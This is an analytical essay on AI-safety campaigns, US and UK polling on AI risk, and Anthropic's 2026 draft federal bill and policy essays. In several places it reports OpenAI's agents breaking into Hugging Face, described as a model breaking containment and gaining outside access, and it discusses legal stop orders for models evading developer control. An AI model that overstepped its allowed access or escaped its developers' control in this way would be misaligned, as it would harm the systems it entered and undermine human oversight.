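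Labs also have a stake in NIST. Anthropic's *Policy* calls for well-funded teams there and says the company submits its models to CAISI, the testing center inside NIST, before release. An outside organization does not need a lab's consent to comment on a NIST draft or join a European working group, but it does need evidence about which tests work on the most capable models, and much of that evidence is inside the labs. Publications by evaluators such as METR are one of the few ways this evidence can reach a standards committee other than through lab employees.

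## Public opinion measured by polls, experiments and campaigns

Culpepper expects business to have the most influence on issues that few voters follow, such as the work of standards committees. Several outside organizations have instead warned the public about AI directly. These campaigns can change policy only if they change public opinion and politicians then act on it.

### The main campaigns

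| Date | Campaign | What it asked for | Prominent supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute's pause letter | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety's statement | Making the risk of extinction a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
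| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute | An international halt to work on superintelligence | — |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence | A ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry |

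The three lab chiefs signed the 2023 statement, which contained no particular policy proposal, and their signatures made its warning more credible. They did not sign the 2025 statement, in which campaigners proposed a measure that would have stopped work their companies were doing.

Their warnings still reach voters through politicians who distrust them. After winning his race in November 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI risks human extinction, NDTV Profit reported. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence, which is close to what the book and the 2025 statement asked for.

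ControlAI asked British parliamentarians, one at a time, to support a statement that cites the extinction warnings of scientists and AI company chiefs and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. About 60 early meetings produced 20 signatures, or one for every three meetings. By its 2025 report, the group had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and had more than 110 UK lawmakers in its coalition, more than one for every two people briefed. ControlAI's staff may have become more persuasive, or lawmakers may have found it easier to sign once many colleagues had. Some may also have signed without a briefing. However, signing carries little risk for a backbencher, and Britain's promised law on frontier AI had still not passed in 2025.

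### Polls that repeat the same question

On April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. It repeated the question that November, after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit (YouGov, 2023), and again after the book and the superintelligence statement came out (YouGov, 2026).

| Date of poll | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
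|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

After three years of warnings, the total was almost the same as at the start. The first poll came shortly after the pause letter, so opinion may have jumped before then. But in a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, included in AI Impacts' list of AI surveys, 55% of Americans were worried about an existential threat from AI. The wording differed from YouGov's, but the fear was clearly common before any of the four campaigns.

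Concern may have dipped between the last two YouGov polls. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% were concerned in a late 2024 survey with nearly the same wording. If that survey is comparable, concern rose by nine points over the next 16 months, more than sampling error would usually explain. The book and the superintelligence statement came out during those months, but so did many stronger AI models.

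There is also a growing political divide within the totals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% by September 2026, while conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the campaigners' arguments had caused the change, concern would probably have risen at least somewhat among conservatives too. Party loyalty seems a better explanation, since Donald Trump had sided with the AI industry and called warnings about AI a hoax. Bannon's signature in 2025 doesn't seem to have won over many conservatives.

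In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) compares opinion before and just after the extinction statement. Asked to name up to three likely causes of human extinction, 7% of Britons chose AI in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. No other cause gained. Support for government contingency plans against threats from robots and AI rose by 20 points to 64%. The 15 months between the polls also included ChatGPT's release, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, so the statement explains at most part of the rise. Britons became no more likely to expect extinction in their lifetimes.

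Broader measures of unease about AI don't closely track the campaigns either. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) finds that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of that rise came in the first two years. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. If the two 2023 campaigns raised that share, the effect had worn off within two years.

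### How wording changes the result

In polls from 2026, the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI ranges from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports how many registered voters thought extinction likely. In the Politico poll that The Blaze describes, people chose from several levels of risk. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which people answered questions about a list of dangers.

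| Poll in 2026 | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC and Washington Post, October | "High risk" of extinction | 33% |
| Politico, September | "Significant" risk or "almost certain" | 37% |
| YouGov, March–April | Very or somewhat concerned | 45% |
| Politico, September | At least a "moderate" risk | 63% |

Politico's headline figure of 63% depends on counting people who chose "moderate". Leaving them out brings the result close to that of the ABC poll. (A London research firm called Public First ran the Politico poll. It is not the American political network of the same name.)

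A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the phrase "how concerned" in YouGov's question is ambiguous. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might still say they are concerned because it would be so terrible. When YouGov asked in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI, even though "a technology" includes both AI and nuclear weapons. Many people are probably expressing general unease rather than estimating the danger.

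Polls that advocates commission can produce much higher numbers. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors stricter rules, surveyed 1,001 voters with YouGov in the summer of 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* reports that 76% worried that machines would threaten humanity and 82% wanted slower development. YouGov's own polls that year found 43% to 46% of adults concerned about extinction. YouGov collected the answers in both cases, so the gap probably comes from the questions, though the institute surveyed only voters, while YouGov's own polls covered all adults. Polls not commissioned by advocates can also produce high numbers, as Politico's did, so the exact question is a better guide to a poll's results than the sponsor.

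Wording also matters for the best-known number from the midterms. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit. Gallup found only 39% that year who thought it did more harm than good. But Gallup offered a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% took it. Only 9% said it did more good. Among people who chose a side, the share saying "harm" was

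39 ÷ (39 + 9) ≈ 81%

Gallup's data could support a headline figure of 39% or 81%, so the exit poll doesn't show that opinion had soured by nearly 30 points since Gallup's survey. A fairer comparison is with other polls that push people to take a side. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports that 57% of voters told NBC News in March that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and the ABC poll found in October that 57% of adults thought AI was bad for society. That comparison suggests that negative opinion had risen by perhaps ten points by Election Day, though the NBC, ABC and exit polls also asked different questions.

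Support for a pause depends just as much on the question. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same survey, puts support for a pause between 45% and 51% in each of six countries. Days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans preferred slowing AI down to stopping it completely, which very few wanted. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Campaigners for a moratorium and lobbyists against one could each have cited an accurate poll from the same week.

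### Experiments on extinction warnings

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message by randomly assigning who sees it. Comparing polls over time can't do this because too much else changes. Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits.

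Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, they found that extinction warnings increased concern about catastrophic risks and did not reduce concern about current harms.

The result is good evidence that individuals can worry about two things at once, but a summit or committee has less capacity to address both. The same review notes that the experiments don't show how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Critics of Bletchley's guest list and program raised this kind of concern.

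*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. Talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment, make technology executives more prominent in policy debates, or let companies steer discussion toward the future, and that effect would then have to draw attention away from present harms. The paper questions each step. For example, companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands, and an executive might be prominent simply because the company is large.

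An online experiment is a limited guide to campaigns because seeing a few headlines in a survey is very different from hearing a warning repeatedly for months while opponents answer it, and an immediate change in someone's answers may not last. Hoes and Gilardi also varied the message, but the seat-at-the-table claim is partly about who delivers it. A more direct test would show everyone the same warning but attribute it at random to a lab's chief executive, a professor or a nonprofit. If the executive's version were no more persuasive, building frontier models would give a campaigner little advantage with the public.

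### Whom the public trusts

Surveys show low public trust in companies to use AI responsibly. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to do so in 2026, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. The question covered all businesses, not just frontier labs, but CBS News found that people were similarly reluctant to trust AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves.

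Scientists have a much better reputation. In a Pew survey from October 2024, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. That question wasn't about AI, so the comparison with Gallup is loose, but the result suggests that a scientist like Bengio has an advantage over a lab chief when speaking to the public. Opinion of nonprofits is harder to judge, because most people have probably never heard of METR or Encode. Distrust of companies may even help a lab that warns against its own product, if listeners think it has no reason to exaggerate. Ossoff's remark about bunkers works partly for that reason.

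Neither American party had a clear lead on AI before the midterms. In the NBC poll from March, 20% of voters thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% chose Democrats, while 33% said neither was doing a good job and 24% saw no difference. Republican pollster Bill McInturff, whose firm helped conduct the poll, called the issue "up for grabs". A month later, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported 51% for Democrats and 46% for Republicans. Almost nobody in the Fox poll was undecided, so many respondents were probably choosing between parties they didn't trust on AI.

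### Rival causes of worry

In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, far more people were very concerned about misleading deepfakes (63%), a decline of human oversight in decision-making (57%) and the erosion of privacy (54%) than about the end of the human race (18%). The decline of human oversight, the second-highest answer, is the closest item on the list to the loss of control that safety organizations warn about, though respondents may have been thinking of automated decisions on job applications or insurance claims.

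Fear of job losses probably best explains the recent change in young adults' views of AI. Pew found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. In Gallup's surveys, the share of the same age group expecting job losses rose by 13 points in a year, and the share believing AI does more harm than good rose by 11. The first increase may not have caused the second, but belief that AI does more harm than good rose most in this age group. Both the heads of AI labs and their critics have predicted job losses, so this fear can't be attributed to either side alone.

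Data centers turn AI into a local dispute over land, water and electricity. In TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), 61% of likely voters opposed building more of them. Water or the environment was the most common main worry, at 32%, while 18% expressed a general distrust or dislike of AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by researchers who let 1,000 adults explain their views in their own words, reports that 28% mentioned the environment and 13% mentioned distrust of AI or its industry. A commentary on the same site, *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centers as separate, which seems right given these results. A safety group would greatly overestimate its following if it counted every opponent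 of a local data center as a supporter.

**Harm to children** worries people across the political spectrum. Quinnipiac University (2025) found Americans broadly united in concern about AI's effect on the youngest generation. In the YouGov survey about technology in general, 79% were concerned about children's development, almost twice as many as were concerned about the end of the human race. Neither result is about chatbots alone. Politicians also treat child safety differently from catastrophic risk. Trump's December 2025 order, for example, included an exception for child safety.

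Of the dangers in ABC's October 2026 poll, hacking overlaps most with what AI safety organizations had predicted. 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI breaking into secure computer systems, more than for any other danger reported, including job losses at 65%. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier. NDTV Profit attributes the growth of public concern during 2026 to the backlash against data centers and a series of AI-enabled hacks. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, nobody can say how much the incidents added to the 73%, or whether the labs' own failures alarmed the public more than years of open letters had.

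### Opinion and priority at the ballot box

Voters can hold an alarming opinion without acting on it. In The Argument's poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and didn't rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2% who did both. Among voters who expected extinction, the share who made AI a priority was therefore

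2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7%

That is close to the 6% among voters in general. The figures are rounded, so the true share could be a few points higher or lower, but believing that AI would probably end humanity made little difference to what people said they cared about in politics. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives. A campaign that persuades more people that AI could be fatal might therefore gain very few votes.

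Exit polls can make an issue look more decisive than it was when voters can name many major factors. More than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, and *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) found that AI data centers were a major factor for over half. But about nine in ten named government corruption as a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When CBS asked for the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

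Data centers seem to have affected some votes. The researchers writing in Talking Points Memo found that people who opposed them were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. By the researchers' count, voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. These votes are the clearest case of the public changing AI policy directly, although they decided where companies may build, not what their models may do.

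Federal policy on frontier models has responded much less. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, yet Congress had passed no binding rules for frontier models by the midterms. Asked whether the federal government should block state AI laws, 40% were opposed, 31% were in favor and 30% weren't sure. Legislators on either side could expect many of their voters to have no opinion.

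The midterm results may make lawmakers less willing to ignore the issue. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden now at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, said that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit. His group wants more regulation, so he has an interest in making that prediction. The new AI caucus and Trahan's stricter draft fit his prediction, but neither imposes any requirements on labs yet.

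## Anthropic's policy record and the record of people who left the labs

By the midterms, Anthropic and several researchers who had quit frontier labs were all calling for stricter AI rules. They had started from similar positions. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company more narrowly focused on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and went into advocacy. Comparing what each obtained tests the seat-at-the-table claim better than comparing a lab with a student network, although it still compares a large company with individuals.

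Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes taking part in policy discussions in Washington as a big part of Anthropic's stated strategy. Dario Amodei gives lobbying a smaller part in his latest account, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, and relies more on rivals copying Anthropic. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice "almost without fail", though only the companies could confirm this.

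Amodei also claims that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He concedes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that a company that isn't in the lead can still influence its rivals, though less strongly. If so, a safety-minded developer could give up some speed and keep part of its influence over other labs.

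### What Anthropic asked for in 2026

Before 2026, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws and export controls. Amodei explained in a June essay that the dangers had been too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for lawmakers to target them well. He now wanted the government to treat frontier models like airplanes. A qualified third party would test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The company's Advanced AI Framework, released with the essay, set out these duties for developers. Anthropic said the framework also called for public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from.

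Amodei went further in September and called for the industry to slow down. In his November essay, he turned that call into principles for a federal law.

| Request | Essay | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside testing | June | No federal law; six companies promised to use an external auditor |
| Government power to block dangerous models | June | No dedicated power |
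| Evaluators with employee-like access to labs | September | In place at Anthropic; OpenAI promised the same |
| Governments and industry jointly controlling the pace of AI | September | None |
| Cooperation with China on safety | September | A channel for reporting incidents |
| A wait of 60–90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successors | November | No law; Anthropic plans to try 14 days |
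| Tighter export controls | September and November | Three bills under negotiation for inclusion in a defense bill |

None of Anthropic's safety requests had become binding federal law. The nonprofits hadn't won any binding federal law that year either, so Anthropic did no worse than they did by this measure. The record suggests that building frontier models wasn't enough to overcome a divided Congress and a president who opposed regulation.

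Anthropic's record in the states is better, at least by Amodei's account. He wrote that the company had helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Anthropic's policy chief had criticized the New York bill, which makes that part of the claim awkward.

Anthropic could also slow itself down, which no nonprofit can do. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the November essay, says the company moved the start of its next model's training from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protection against theft, and that it reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.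 But the 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law. That gap supports his argument that a lab can't go very far alone, and limits what a lab can achieve by example.

Anthropic had gone public that month in the largest stock market debut in history. Its shares rose more than 10% on the day Amodei announced the delay. They had fallen the week before, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. Still, investors did not obviously punish the company for caution. In an Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times ran in September, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that calls for caution seemed partly meant to win over investors before the labs went public.

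Few people outside the company seemed satisfied with the November proposals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported "a chilly reception". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) acknowledged that the proposals were more detailed and set clearer limits than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat whose bill with Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

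### The draft federal bill

On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The company confirmed the same day that it was circulating a draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would have required frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

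According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would have made the Commerce Department the only federal agency able to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The model would have had to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

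Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, found further limits in the text:

- The commerce secretary would have to approve each case personally and explain how and when the harm could occur.
- The government would have to prove that no less restrictive measure would work, and the judge would give no deference to its view.
- Each order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case again.

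Keeping a model switched off for a year would therefore take nine successive orders. Wiblin wasn't sure that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would qualify as "present or impending", the bill's wording for an imminent risk.

The draft would also have stopped states from requiring labs to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents, which are the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Another clause listed a state's power to suspend, by law or court order, a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. As Wiblin points out, the leaked text didn't connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, so states would have kept that power unless someone corrected the draft. This mattered in practice because eight states suing OpenAI were asking for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate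 safeguards existed, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

#### The critics' reading

Mowshowitz collected the first reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin of Encode was "viscerally angry" and thought the bill would protect people less against catastrophe than existing law does. He objected that the bill would require the court to consider the harm a stop order did to the developer but listed nothing to weigh against that harm.

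Anthropic's June framework had said that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not have overridden any of them. This criticism is hard to answer because it doesn't depend on sharing Bores's view of preemption.

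Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic for proposing one at all. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act, the House bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, by giving auditors continuing work and better access to information, but was much weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Because the bill didn't require auditors to be licensed by the government, he also expected auditors to compete for the labs' business by offering cheap and undemanding audits.

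#### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language for a few offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. He defended a demanding court standard as protection against abuse of a substantial power. He said the damage threshold came directly from California law, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI bill that left state and federal regulation unconstrained.

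He is more persuasive on the summer's incidents than on preemption. Mowshowitz complained that the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the bill's thresholds, because it killed nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage. That is a fair objection to the limits on stop orders. But according to Cimino, the draft separately required labs to report any model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems, which seems to describe the Hugging Face case. The draft also let a court halt a lab's internal use of a model, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

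Cimino promised clearer preemption language that would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model. Wiblin noted that states still couldn't halt a model themselves. He suggested letting state attorneys general petition the same court as the commerce secretary, so that public safety wouldn't depend on one official. A judge would still have guarded against abuse, which was Cimino's stated reason for involving the court.

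#### What changed by November

Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive. By October 20, the company had said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei's November essay then went well beyond Cimino's promises.

| Issue | June proposals | October draft bill | November essay |
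|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies it authorizes and inspects | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom labs may pay | Government agencies or licensed private bodies |
| When the government can stop a model | Its risks are unacceptable in light of outside testing | A judge finds an imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold | Its capabilities pass set limits without matching safeguards |
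| State laws | States keep full authority unless Congress passes a strong law | Federal law overrides states on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | States may go further than the federal minimum |

Outside critics probably prompted the October promise, because it came within days of their complaints and addressed them specifically. The November change has other possible explanations. Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, and Lau and colleagues count six more governorships for the party, bringing its total to 30. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, had therefore endorsed a federal minimum before Amodei did. An essay commits a company to less than bill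 text does, so the next draft that Anthropic sends to Congress will be better evidence of its position.

### How secure a builder's access is

In Semafor's judgment, Anthropic's opposition to preemption put it at odds with the administration in 2025, when most technology companies were courting Trump. In February 2026 the administration banned the company from the Pentagon as a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products the government considers a danger to its systems.

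Anthropic suffered a second setback in June. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, it suspended access to two models on June 12 because of US export restrictions and restored access on July 1, a day after the government lifted them. Amodei had asked that month for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and the administration restricted Anthropic's models using a law designed for a different purpose. Mowshowitz thought this ad hoc use of the law had damaged relations with American allies and that a formal mechanism would be much better.

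Amodei still signed the White House accord alongside the other chief executives on September 29, seven months after the Pentagon ban, most likely because officials could punish Anthropic but couldn't ignore its models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate, most visible among Trump officials, to the company's announcement of Mythos in April. This is good evidence that building frontier models gives a company access to the government that lasts through a serious dispute. No advocacy group had a comparable way to regain access to the White House.

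The quarrel may also have changed what Anthropic asked for. Bullock suggested that a company that distrusted the president might want to limit the rulemaking and shutdown powers, which a hostile administration could most easily abuse. Wiblin made a similar point, noting that some officials seemed eager to extract political concessions from the company. If they are right, the government's power to ban its products gave Anthropic a reason to weaken a safety measure it had itself proposed, while outside organizations have less to fear from such a power.

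Fear of the White House can't explain the whole draft, because that fear would have been a reason to leave more power with the states. Hashim and Mowshowitz blame commercial interests, while Cimino says Congress wanted limits on state law in exchange for a federal law. The public evidence doesn't show which mattered most, and all three could have encouraged the same choices.

### Whether Anthropic's roles conflict

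Leicht argued in *Anthropic Against Itself*, before the disputes of 2026, that Anthropic was trying to do too much. Besides building models, it wanted to be a neutral authority on what AI could do, advocate for particular laws, and keep its distance from Trump. Skeptics would discount alarming findings from a company whose favored laws depended on them. If Anthropic moved too far from the rest of the industry, its endorsement would no longer count as industry support, and its distance from the president would reduce its influence with him. Leicht advised Anthropic to cut back on politics and focus on providing trustworthy information, because only a frontier lab could do that.

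The events of 2026 support his view that defying the president has harmful consequences. So far they give less support to his worry that officials would discount the company's warnings, since the administration was alarmed by Mythos two months after banning the company from the Pentagon. Officials may have trusted the warning because others could check the software vulnerabilities. A claim about loss of control would be harder to verify, so a reputation for neutrality might matter more in that case.

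Leicht also explains how Anthropic's support could help a bill pass. The company's positions usually fall between those of safety organizations and the rest of the industry, so people in policy discussions reason that a bill it accepts can't be too extreme. This helps legislators answer the charge that they are trying to stop AI. But he doubts that Anthropic's support decided much in California. SB 1047 was vetoed despite the company's attempt at a compromise, and he suspects that SB 53 would have passed without its support.

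The same cover can help a weak bill. If the lab best known for safety proposes a high bar for stop orders, a legislator who wants a lower one looks extreme by comparison. Hashim raised a separate concern that the October draft would forestall stronger regulation when policymakers seemed unusually open to it. Safety advocates may have reduced both risks by publicly attacking the draft within days, but they could do so only because someone had leaked it.

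### Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, and British officials soon cited him, among others, on AI risk. His authority came mostly from decades of research on neural networks, much of it done before he joined the company. Yoshua Bengio, a scientist of similar standing, built his career at a university, and governments have given him several official roles. Leaving Google let Hinton speak freely and made his warning news, but Bengio's career suggests that a scientist that prominent can influence policy without a lab job.

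Kokotajlo had no such reputation when he left OpenAI. In September 2026 the Associated Press still asked for his opinion of the labs' campaign for caution. If his influence had depended on belonging to a lab, it should have faded by then. His influence may now come more from his later writing, including the forecast *AI 2027*, than from what he saw at OpenAI.

Two former OpenAI insiders testified at the Senate hearings that Leach studied: William Saunders, who had been an employee, and Helen Toner, who had been a board member. Toner also worked at CSET, so only Saunders's invitation is clear evidence that having worked at a lab helps someone get invited to testify.

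#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His X account was less than a week old and had no followers when he posted, according to The Stanford Review, a student publication. His thread later reached 175 million views, and 27 members of Congress, about 5%, reposted it. Within two days he had appeared on Fox News, CBS News and MSNBC.

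Coxon owed nearly all of this attention to his job, which supports the idea that working at a lab gives a person standing. But he gained his audience by leaving, which contradicts the idea that only those who stay have that standing. Someone who resigns also gives up a job, so listeners have more reason to believe the warning than if a current executive gave it, though a person can do this only once per job.

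The policy effect is much less clear. Coxon wanted a pause. Amodei published his call to slow down days later, and the timing suggests that the resignation added to the pressure on him. But Amodei rejected a pause, and the Associated Press reported that the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to highlight their own safety work. Bores later cited Coxon's departure, along with the Hugging Face break-in, as a reason to reject Anthropic's draft bill. This is slight evidence that Coxon influenced the policy agenda, but no legal provision can yet be linked to Coxon.

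People who leave the labs don't all want the same thing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the new talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from present dangers such as military uses of AI. Kokotajlo complained that the companies' talk would use up the political will to prevent a catastrophe.

Employees who stay can press for change from inside, at some risk to their jobs. Wiblin reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings and gave each a different reason. The company later referred to a larger breach of trust without saying exactly what it was. Wiblin still thinks staff pressure has worked well for the modest effort involved, because labs fear losing the people they need. Amodei's story about recruits relies on the same fear. Outside organizations can also use this fear by publicizing what a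 lab does and letting its employees react.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, about 1,300 employees of American frontier labs signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the government to slow the "frontier of automated AI development". Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, gave organizational support.

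The letter partly supports both sides of the debate over whether people worried about AI should work at the labs. The nonprofits could help organize a campaign across rival companies, which would have been hard for any single lab. But the signatures carried weight because the signers build the models. If every worried researcher had stayed out of the labs, the letter would have resembled the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter, whose request the labs ignored.

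Company leaders took up the letter's theme about six weeks later. Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title as the letter, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours. In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period before new models help to build their successors, a specific form of what the employees had asked for. The idea went from a letter organized with nonprofit help to a lab's legislative program in four months, though Amodei may have reached it independently, since the Hugging Face break-in gave everyone the same reason to worry.

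The Stanford Review alleges a coordinated operation in which people connected to effective altruism planned to use the break-in, the letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence over AI policy. Much of its evidence is past jobs, shared donors and Effective Altruism Forum accounts. The Review also notes that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that Kokotajlo and Encode's Nathan Calvin reposted the thread within 15 minutes.

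Some coordination clearly took place. Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that he had counseled Coxon before the resignation, and timing a newspaper interview to match an announcement takes planning. But campaigns of every kind coordinate like this, and the organizers didn't hide their role in the letter, which credited the two nonprofits. The Review printed no response from them. Its account of the network also contains at least one doubtful link. It says Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but the institute's president is Max Tegmark.

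The charge of manipulation is weaker. Shared friends and funders can explain why people agreed or acted quickly, but they don't show that anyone misled the 1,300 signatories or directed the companies. Calvin also publicly attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October, even though the Review places Anthropic in the same network.

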